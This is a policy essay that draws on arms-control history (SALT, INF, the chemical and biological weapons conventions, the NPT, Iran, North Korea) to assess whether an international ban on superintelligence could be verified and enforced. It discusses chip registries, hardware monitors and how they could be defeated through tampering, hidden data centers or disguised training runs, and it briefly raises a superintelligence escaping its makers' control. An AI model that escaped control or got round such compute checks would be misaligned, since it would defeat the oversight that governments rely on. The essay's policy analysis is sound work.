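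Technologies that changed over time are better evidence. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their missiles in underground silos and launched spacecraft on larger, liquid-fueled rockets from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides signed SALT.

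Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from peaceful craft. In the 1960s, American intelligence was confident that it could spot a bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty needed no inspectors. A decade later, a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons, and the Americans refused. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Bad relations don't fully explain this, because the superpowers signed SALT II in June 1979 while making no progress on satellites.

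### How much an inspector can safely see

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the tension between catching cheats and keeping secrets as a game. One state could arm secretly. The other can watch it, and can attack or build up its own forces if it sees a reason to. A deal is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

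Suppose a state has ten weapons sites, and its rival needs a 60% chance of catching it if it cheats. Spies alone provide 20%, and each site open to inspectors adds 8 percentage points, so the rival must see five sites. Suppose also that peace is worth 10 to the rival, and that a surprise attack is worth 3 plus 1 for every site it has seen. The inspected state can safely open up to seven sites, so a deal is possible.

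| Situation | Sites the rival must see | Sites the state can safely open | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site adds 1 to the value of an attack | 5 | 7 | Deal with inspections |
| Each site adds 2, because it also holds other secrets | 5 | 3 | No deal |
| Each site adds 2, but satellites raise unaided detection to 60% | 0 | 3 | Deal without inspections |

In the middle row, talks can fail even if nobody plans to cheat. The model also implies that if inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a rival would learn of a dash for a decisive weapon as it began, and would be no worse off than if the same dash had happened without a treaty. This partly answers the objection that any AI agreement would collapse because breakout is too easy, but only if detection is nearly instant.

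Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty expected to find out about any new one before long. Spies were worse at measuring a ship's exact weight, which is consistent with the violations of the Washington Naval Treaty. But governments thought ships slightly over the limit mattered little.

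They couldn't do the same for aircraft, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have revealed what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France, and France might have stopped believing the promise if it had seen how few weapons Britain had. The Allies had already inspected Germany's forces after the First World War, and British and French officials thought the inspections worked. But from 1925 the German military secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

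After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. The agency that hid Iraq's weapons work also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide a laboratory. Any inspection thorough enough to show that Iraq had stopped its weapons work would also have helped people trying to assassinate him.

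They conclude that without this conflict between openness and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. That probably claims too much, because inspections can't settle a dispute if the other side has already made up its mind. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, and they searched hundreds of sites, including palaces, without finding stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The United States still invaded the following March.

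The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can handle the problem. American negotiators first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realized that the United States couldn't accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. They settled for continuous monitoring of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made both banned and permitted missiles, so the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty.

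The two studies disagree about why the missile freeze failed in 1964 and SALT succeeded, although Jane Vaynman co-wrote both. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles themselves had become easier to recognize and satellites had little to do with it. Both changes probably helped. Supporters of an AI ban can likewise try to improve detection or require companies to build data centers that are easier to inspect.

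### When enemies sign

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to sign an agreement when politics in one of them is changing. A new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or mass protests make other governments less sure of their beliefs about that country.

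Suppose a treaty is worth 4 to a state if its rival is honest and −6 if the rival cheats, and inspections reduce the loss from cheating to 2. A state that is 90% sure its rival will cheat loses on average with or without inspections. If the rival gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 50%, a treaty is worth 1 on average with inspections and −1 without them. Vaynman calls this path "risking", because the state tries an inspected treaty while still having no particular reason to trust its rival. In "hedging", states that used to trust each other become less certain, so they put their informal understanding in writing and add light monitoring, such as exchanges of reports.

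The INF Treaty is an example of risking. American officials couldn't tell whether Mikhail Gorbachev's government really wanted to disarm, and Soviet advisers were wondering how the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the 1986 midterm elections would affect Ronald Reagan. The theory suggests that the United States and China could agree on AI without first becoming friends, but they would need strong inspections. Political change can also end agreements, so the conditions that make a treaty possible may not last.

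### Germ weapons and gas

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban similar things, but only the chemical one has inspectors. The biological convention, in force since 1975, bans members from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and broke it from the start. Its secret program employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organization called Biopreparat that officially developed medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American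 and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the program was real, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

Those visits suggest that regular inspections could have raised the alarm, though the experts knew where to look because a defector had told them. Diplomats negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but it fell into the dead zone. The United States rejected it, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing American biodefense work and drug companies' secrets.

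The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its inspectors verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, but under limits. Vaynman and Volpe say industry sought these limits to protect trade secrets. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, but in the treaty's first 25 years none did.

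Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission had removed all of the declared stock by the following summer. But investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and dropped chlorine on several towns. Inspectors had noticed gaps in Syria's declaration for years. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, they began looking into more than 100 sites that may have been part of the program.

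Inspections in Syria worked well for what the government declared but badly for what it hid. Chlorine couldn't be removed because Syria needed it to clean drinking water. The inspections did lead to the removal of most of the nerve agent, and inspectors' samples helped establish who was responsible for later attacks.

The two conventions differ in more than inspections. The chemical treaty came after the Cold War, when the United States and Russia both wanted to get rid of aging shells, and a gas stockpile is far bulkier than a freezer of germs. Inspectors therefore deserve only part of the credit for the 72,000 tonnes destroyed. But they gave each side proof that the other was destroying its weapons, which the biological treaty has never provided.

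### Where AI belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They reason that military and civilian AI will look alike from outside, so inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings. They argue that no state will allow such access, because armies and companies will use AI for almost everything.

This is a strong argument against a ban on military AI alone. But a ban on superintelligence would forbid any large enough training run, military or civilian, so inspectors wouldn't need to know its purpose. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, applies the same theory to each stage of an AI model's life and finds that compute offers the most promising way to tell military uses from civilian ones, a distinction that a ban on superintelligence wouldn't require.

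| Activity | Telling forbidden from permitted | Integration | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | The site is easy to spot, but its workload isn't | High | A factory making banned and permitted missiles |
| Small experiments | Very hard | High | Biological research |
| Use of finished models | Very hard until it does harm | Very high | Cyber weapons |

Large training runs do well on only some of the four attributes. Thousands of chips drawing tens of megawatts are easy to detect. But a company can use the same chips to train a model or to serve customers, and switch between them within hours. A navy can't turn a freighter into a battleship that fast. Training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, which gives it a recognizable pattern. That pattern is becoming less reliable because a growing share of training has the model attempt problems and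 learn from the results, which looks much like ordinary use.

Integration is the other difficulty. A data center may hold the designs of unreleased models and the files of banks, hospitals and armed forces. An inspector could also learn how to sabotage the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries' attention. The problem resembles the one with Saddam's palaces, but governments could reduce it by requiring large clusters that can train models to be kept separate from sensitive customers. The monitored sites that Scher and colleagues propose would make this separation easier. Separation would be expensive, but integration is high partly because of how companies arrange their buildings.

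Small experiments are much closer to the dead zone. A few researchers with a rack of chips can test a new training method, and from outside the building they look no different from researchers improving a spam filter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review training data for forbidden improvements, such as too much text written by other AI models. Inspectors could only do this at laboratories they knew about, and they would see most of what those laboratories consider secret.

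For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend limiting how states use them instead of what they own, though they admit that this works only after the damage is done. Like the wartime restraint on gas, limits on use suit finished models better than superintelligence. Even with finished models, the victim of a cyberattack may struggle to prove who was responsible.

### The proposed checks

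*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also treats large training runs as a stand-in for dangerous AI. It proposes setting aside chips that can't support a large training run, such as those in personal computers, then verifying that the rest aren't being used for one. Researchers have proposed five main kinds of check.

| Check | What it could show | State in late 2026 | What would defeat it |
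|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it is | Scattered company records, no international registry | Chips that changed hands before it began, or false entries |
| Data-center inspection | What declared chips are doing | Possible now | Undeclared sites |
| Hardware that reports its workload | Whether a training run breaks the limit | Mostly research | Tampering, hidden flaws or disguised work |
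| Satellites and other intelligence | Large undeclared sites | Already in use | Small or well-hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Patchy legal protection | Fear, loyalty or a very small team |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. It also cites a judgment that the most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, aren't yet feasible. With existing methods, inspectors could probably confirm an honest company's claims, but they would have more trouble catching a company that controlled the building and was determined to deceive them.

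Engineers hope to solve this with devices that show whether chips are being used within the rules and reveal nothing else, as the sensor at the Soviet factory did for missiles. If such devices worked, governments could check large training runs without exposing much else. Much of Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism then wouldn't apply to a compute limit, because an inspector would need a count of operations but not the algorithm.

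The obstacle is that both sides must trust the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* finds that existing commercial security chips probably aren't good enough, because their makers design them for lower stakes and hurry to get them to market. A rival might also hide a weakness in the design, as some people suspect the NSA did with two American encryption standards. One remedy is for each bloc to make its own security processor, and for the device to shut down if their results differ. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores monitoring the link between a data center and the outside world instead, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

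Testers could also take apart one device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The chance rises to over 99.99% for 10,000 devices but is only 0.1% for a single device, and one compromised device may be enough to steal a finished model. Random testing is therefore much better at enforcing a limit on large training runs than at keeping dangerous weights from leaking.

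Even perfect devices reveal nothing about chips that don't have them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and divides the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to stay manageable because so few companies can make the chips. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, much as finding undeclared sarin was in Syria.

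Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Epoch AI was cataloging only large sites, so a serious search would find many more chips. Even then, they think about a million could remain unaccounted for. If one state gathered 1% of those missing chips in a secret site, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five months.

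Satellites would have a fair chance of finding a site that size. In one test, software that looks for data centers in satellite images found every one that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of 10,000 rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the test didn't include data centers that anyone was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips.

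The MIRI draft sets a limit too strict for satellites to enforce. A site with 1,000 H100s, far too small for that software to find reliably, could exceed 10^24 operations in about two weeks. A coalition would need a nearly complete list of chips from the first day and would depend on spies and informers to find any chips missing from it.

Several imperfect ways of detecting a secret site can be effective when combined. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of finding the site, electricity records 40% and a whistleblower 30%, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 79%, more than the 53% that was enough to deter cheating in an earlier example. If the site is a tenth as big, and the chances fall to 10%, 10% and 20%, the combined chance is only 35%. Informers matter more as projects shrink, because a person who works in a small laboratory knows what it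 does even if a satellite can't see it. Pasechnik revealed more about Biopreparat than years of surveillance had, but a project with five loyal employees may never have an informer.

The third premise is therefore too sweeping. Large training runs can be inspected if owners declare their chips, and attempting one in secret would be risky. The premise is close to true for small experiments and for private use of models that people have already downloaded. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit most of their plan to projects using thousands of chips for months, and suggest that leaving small users alone could be a benefit because it limits government overreach. But leaving them alone will become less safe as smaller projects become able to produce dangerous AI.

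### Practicing before there is a treaty

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing some of these methods on existing American export controls. Officials could inspect data centers by live video, or tell a buyer at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had secretly resold them couldn't comply. These checks would show where chips are, the first information a treaty would need, but not what they are computing.

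*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers published on November 24, concludes that the available verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures at the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

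The governments themselves are discussing much less. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as an outcome of the summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. The system would rely on each side to report its own incidents, and neither would have to let the other into a data center.

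## Enforcement against cheats and holdouts, and the nuclear example

If inspectors find a secret data center, somebody has to make its owner stop. The fourth premise of the impossibility argument is that nobody can force a great power to stop. Most states aren't great powers, but any state can undermine a ban by cheating in secret, refusing to join, or openly leaving, as Finland and four other countries did with the Mine Ban Treaty.

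A state that cheats in secret wants to keep the benefits of treaty membership, so fear of exposure may be enough to deter it. A holdout has no membership to lose and breaks no promise by building the banned technology. A state that leaves openly has already decided it can bear the consequences, so the others must either stop it before it finishes building the technology or accept the result.

### What makes a threat believable

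Other states can withdraw the benefits of membership, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or bomb it. A threat to do any of these is credible if the enforcer would still want to carry it out after someone had broken the ban. Suppose responding would do the enforcer harm K and stop the project with probability s, and the finished project would do the enforcer harm L. Responding is worthwhile if s × L is greater than K.

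| Response | Cost to the enforcer | Chance of stopping the project | Worthwhile if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw benefits | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| Impose sanctions | 3 | 10% | 30 |
| Sabotage | 10 | 25% | 40 |
| Bomb a weak state | 30 | 50% | 60 |
| Bomb a nuclear-armed state | 130 | 50% | 260 |

These are invented numbers. The last row adds a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would cost the enforcer 1,000.

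A government that puts the harm at 50 would use sanctions or sabotage but wouldn't bomb anyone. One that puts it at 1,000, perhaps because it expects superintelligence to kill everyone, would attack even a nuclear power. The threat's credibility therefore depends on how dangerous the enforcer thinks the technology is. If a government publicly dismisses the danger, cheats have little reason to fear it would go to war.

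Enforcers would also prefer that someone else bear the burden of enforcement. For example, the United States uses sanctions to try to stop Iran from selling oil, but China has kept buying most of it.

### The bargain of 1968

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has different rules for two groups of members. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested them before 1967. They promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they could use civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties by Scher and colleagues' count, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

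The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Its inspectors compare a country's records of uranium and plutonium with what they measure on site. Between visits, they rely on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved the material.

For the treaty's first two decades, inspectors mostly checked what governments declared. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s by doing some of its work on a bomb at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors visited regularly. They discovered the program only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared material, but each government has to accept them separately.

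In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is better understood as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union than as the bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states that diplomats often describe. Both superpowers lost influence whenever another state got the bomb, and each could put pressure on its own allies.

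Suppose each superpower has one ally that wants the bomb. Each new nuclear state lowers each superpower's payoff by 3, and restraining an ally lowers its patron's payoff by 4. Neither superpower would restrain its ally alone, because it would lose 4 to avoid losing 3. If both do it, each loses 4 instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each superpower needs to know that the other is doing its part. Inspections by an international agency help with that.

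The superpowers sometimes acted this way. The Soviet Union badly wanted West Germany to give up the option of building nuclear weapons, and the United States got West Germany to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear weapons programs in the 1970s. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that its satellites had spotted a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Both governments then pressed South Africa not to use the site.

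### How well it worked

Of the 31 to 38 states that considered or began a nuclear weapons program, ten built a bomb and nine still have one. The other 21 to 28 never built one, and nearly all of them have given up trying. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was not the only reason. Sweden, for example, had largely abandoned its program before the treaty existed, and many American allies could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of building their own.

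Four states built their first bomb after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970: India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Only North Korea had joined the treaty beforehand. That total, over more than half a century, is far lower than most experts expected. But Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so an AI ban with the same record would be a failure.

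South Africa, a holdout, built six bombs even though the United States cut off its supply of reactor fuel and the UN imposed an arms embargo in 1977. President F. W. de Klerk ended the program around 1990. Outside pressure probably helped, but the bombs had lost most of their purpose because Cuban troops were leaving neighboring Angola and the Soviet threat was fading. White leaders may also have been unwilling to pass the bombs on to a Black-majority government. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the program in 1993. IAEA inspectors went through years of production records and found no sign that any bomb material was missing.

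North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, cheated, and then left. In 1992 inspectors took samples that contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had made. It refused them access to two suspected waste sites and announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main reactor site but expected that to start a war with hundreds of thousands of casualties. In 1994 North Korea instead agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

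Inspectors had raised the alarm 14 years before that test, so detection did not fail. Sanctions made North Korea poorer, but its leaders valued the bomb more than trade, and the country now has perhaps 50 warheads.

### Iran and the limits of force

Iran has remained in the treaty, and other states have tried nearly every response to its nuclear program. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The UN Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges for enriching uranium, but Iran replaced them within months.

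A deal in 2015 achieved more. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspections, and other states lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. In 2018 Trump abandoned the deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with it. Iran then enriched uranium well beyond the deal's limits. A promise to lift sanctions has to be as credible as the threat to impose them, because otherwise a state gains nothing by complying.

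In June 2025, Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in nine days later. The strikes seriously damaged and delayed the program, but they also made what was left much harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger program in secret.

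The dispute over Iran also caused the treaty's 2026 review conference to fail, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks but had not agreed on a document when the conference ended on May 22. The United States insisted on a sentence declaring that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on facilities under inspection. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the failure, the third in a row, "disastrous for this regime".

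Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue had also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022, and argues that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes. The treaty's obligations don't depend on a conference document, so the failure didn't change any state's legal duties. But six months later, Khotcholava (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that states were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three main parts of the treaty's original bargain.

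The nuclear powers have done the least to keep their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. It had allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two countries own nearly 90% of the world's warheads. Nobody has sanctioned either of them for failing to disarm, while Iran has faced sanctions and bombing even though it is not known to have built a nuclear weapon.

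### What the MIRI draft would allow

Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If the Executive Council agrees the evidence is credible, it can order an inspection, and the suspected state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or require the state to give up chips.

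The draft also allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party can take them against another party or a state that never joined, if it has credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The party must first try measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not use the operation to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

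A treaty can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't joined it. The draft therefore relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, and interprets it as covering an attack on a project that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Many international lawyers reject that interpretation unless the other side is about to attack. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever the treaty says, so it is safer to spell out the rules in advance. Clear rules reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but they also give a ready-made justification to a government that wants to attack a rival for other reasons. The council reviews the attack only afterward.

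A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The NPT requires only three months' notice, and North Korea left with its reactor and plutonium. The rule about chips matters more than the longer notice, because a state that kept 16,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations well before the 12 months were up. But a state that is leaving to build superintelligence won't willingly give up its chips, so the other parties would mainly use the rule to judge when to act.

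Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could each install a switch that permanently disables the other's chips. Using the switch would be far less dangerous than an airstrike, but a false alarm or a quarrel over Taiwan could end with one country shutting down much of the other's economy.

These rules are least useful against the two strongest members. The council acts only if the United States and China both agree, so either can veto an inspection of its own data centers or a finding that it has cheated. The other country could still spy on it and take Protective Actions alone, but it could do that without a treaty.

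### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on mutual sabotage. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first by covertly spoiling training runs and, if necessary, by destroying data centers. Each state knows this, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

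If they are right, the fourth premise is false, because a rival could stop even a great power before it finished, so nobody would have to punish it afterward.

The motive for sabotage is fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research, until one side can hold back its rivals' projects and overpower their armies. The political scientist James Fearon is more skeptical. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even superintelligence would struggle to protect a country from nuclear retaliation, so the loser of the race could still defend itself and would have less reason to risk a war to stop the winner. But his argument concerns a superintelligence that obeys its makers, and a nuclear arsenal is little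 help against one that has escaped their control.

In a June 2026 RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root models the same rivalry and reaches a gloomier result. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore resort to sabotage, whereas in MAIM the threat of it keeps the peace. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a first strike to the model makes the rivalry worse, but adding shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, could make cooperation possible.

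An example with invented payoffs shows how that could work. In the last column, sabotage makes both sides hurry and hide their work, and the added risk of disaster lowers each side's payoff by 2.

| What the two sides do | Payoff to you without shared risk | Payoff to you with shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 3 | 3 |
| Only you sabotage | 4 | 2 |
| Only your rival sabotages | 0 | −2 |
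| Both sabotage | 1 | −1 |

The shared risk turns this from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both sides can leave each other alone if they trust each other to do so. But this result assumes that sabotage makes a disaster more likely. If sabotage mostly slowed dangerous projects down, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, a shared danger would be a reason for more sabotage.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

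In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND strategist Michael Mazarr doubts that a threat of sabotage would deter anyone. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also wouldn't know when to attack, because AI improves in many small steps and intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misunderstanding could start a war. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backward, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

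A ban would partly answer the objection about timing. Whether a rival is close to dominance is a matter of opinion, but inspectors can at least try to establish whether it has trained a model with more than 10^24 operations. A government could announce in advance what it would do about such a violation, though it would still have to find the right data centers and be willing to attack them.

Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own harder to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing data centers. This would make a surprise attack less tempting, but hidden data centers would make a ban much harder to enforce, since inspectors need to know where the chips are. The plan relies on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If it arrived suddenly, a state that had promised not to interfere would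 have little time to change its mind.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper from October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider whether fear of a rival's AI could lead to preventive war, as fear of a rival's growing power has in the past. They find several reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over something as seemingly harmless as a computer program. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories into a war.

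They are writing about a race, and a ban that held would remove much of this danger, but one that seemed to be failing might increase it. American officials have no particular reason to treat a new Chinese data center as an emergency when there is no treaty, because it is one of many. Under a treaty, the same building could be evidence of a secret attempt to build superintelligence, and they might have only weeks to decide how to respond.

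### Enforcement that already exists

Export controls on chips are a milder tool. Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a license to sell advanced AI chips to China. It also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American software or machinery, including in Taiwan. Most companies obey because they can't easily do without American technology. The controls don't require China's consent, which makes them useful against holdouts.

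These controls have slowed China without stopping it. They also differ from ban enforcement, because the United States uses them to stay ahead while its own companies keep building. China can't get them lifted by halting its AI projects, so they give it no reason to halt. A coalition that rewarded countries with chips for joining a ban would have to apply its rules consistently, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own controls.

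Governments have much more power over companies on their own soil. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department used its export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system, although an executive order issued the same month says it creates no licensing requirement.

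China's government can act just as abruptly. In 2020 it halted a record-breaking share sale by the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin.

The American order shows that a government can take a finished model off the market quickly, without a treaty or a new law. It worked because Anthropic keeps its weights private, so customers lost access when the company switched the models off. The order would not have stopped people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. It also didn't test whether a government would shut down its own companies' research for decades, when each month of delay might help a rival. If the government itself were building superintelligence, none of its departments would order it to stop.

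### Who would police the United States and China?

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare how states have governed powerful military technologies. They find a strong precedent for only one multilateral model, which they call "NPT+" after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It combines keeping the technology from spreading with agreed norms for how those who have it may use it. They find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

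The 1972 treaty on missile defense is a partial exception. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit systems for shooting down each other's missiles, and the treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. These systems were the only way to protect a city from a nuclear missile, but they worked badly at the time, so neither side gave up much.

An NPT+ for AI would let the United States and China keep the most advanced systems, stop other states from getting them, and set rules such as keeping AI away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. This could limit terrorism and reduce the number of competitors. It would not prevent superintelligence, because the two countries most able to build it would be allowed to continue. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect this approach to work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons, since software is easy to copy and ordinary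 people use AI every day.

IAEA inspections apply mostly to regional powers, and great powers have never accepted anything as intrusive. The superpowers did inspect some of each other's missile sites during and after the Cold War, but those inspections covered particular weapons. An AI ban would need access to data centers that serve much of the economy.

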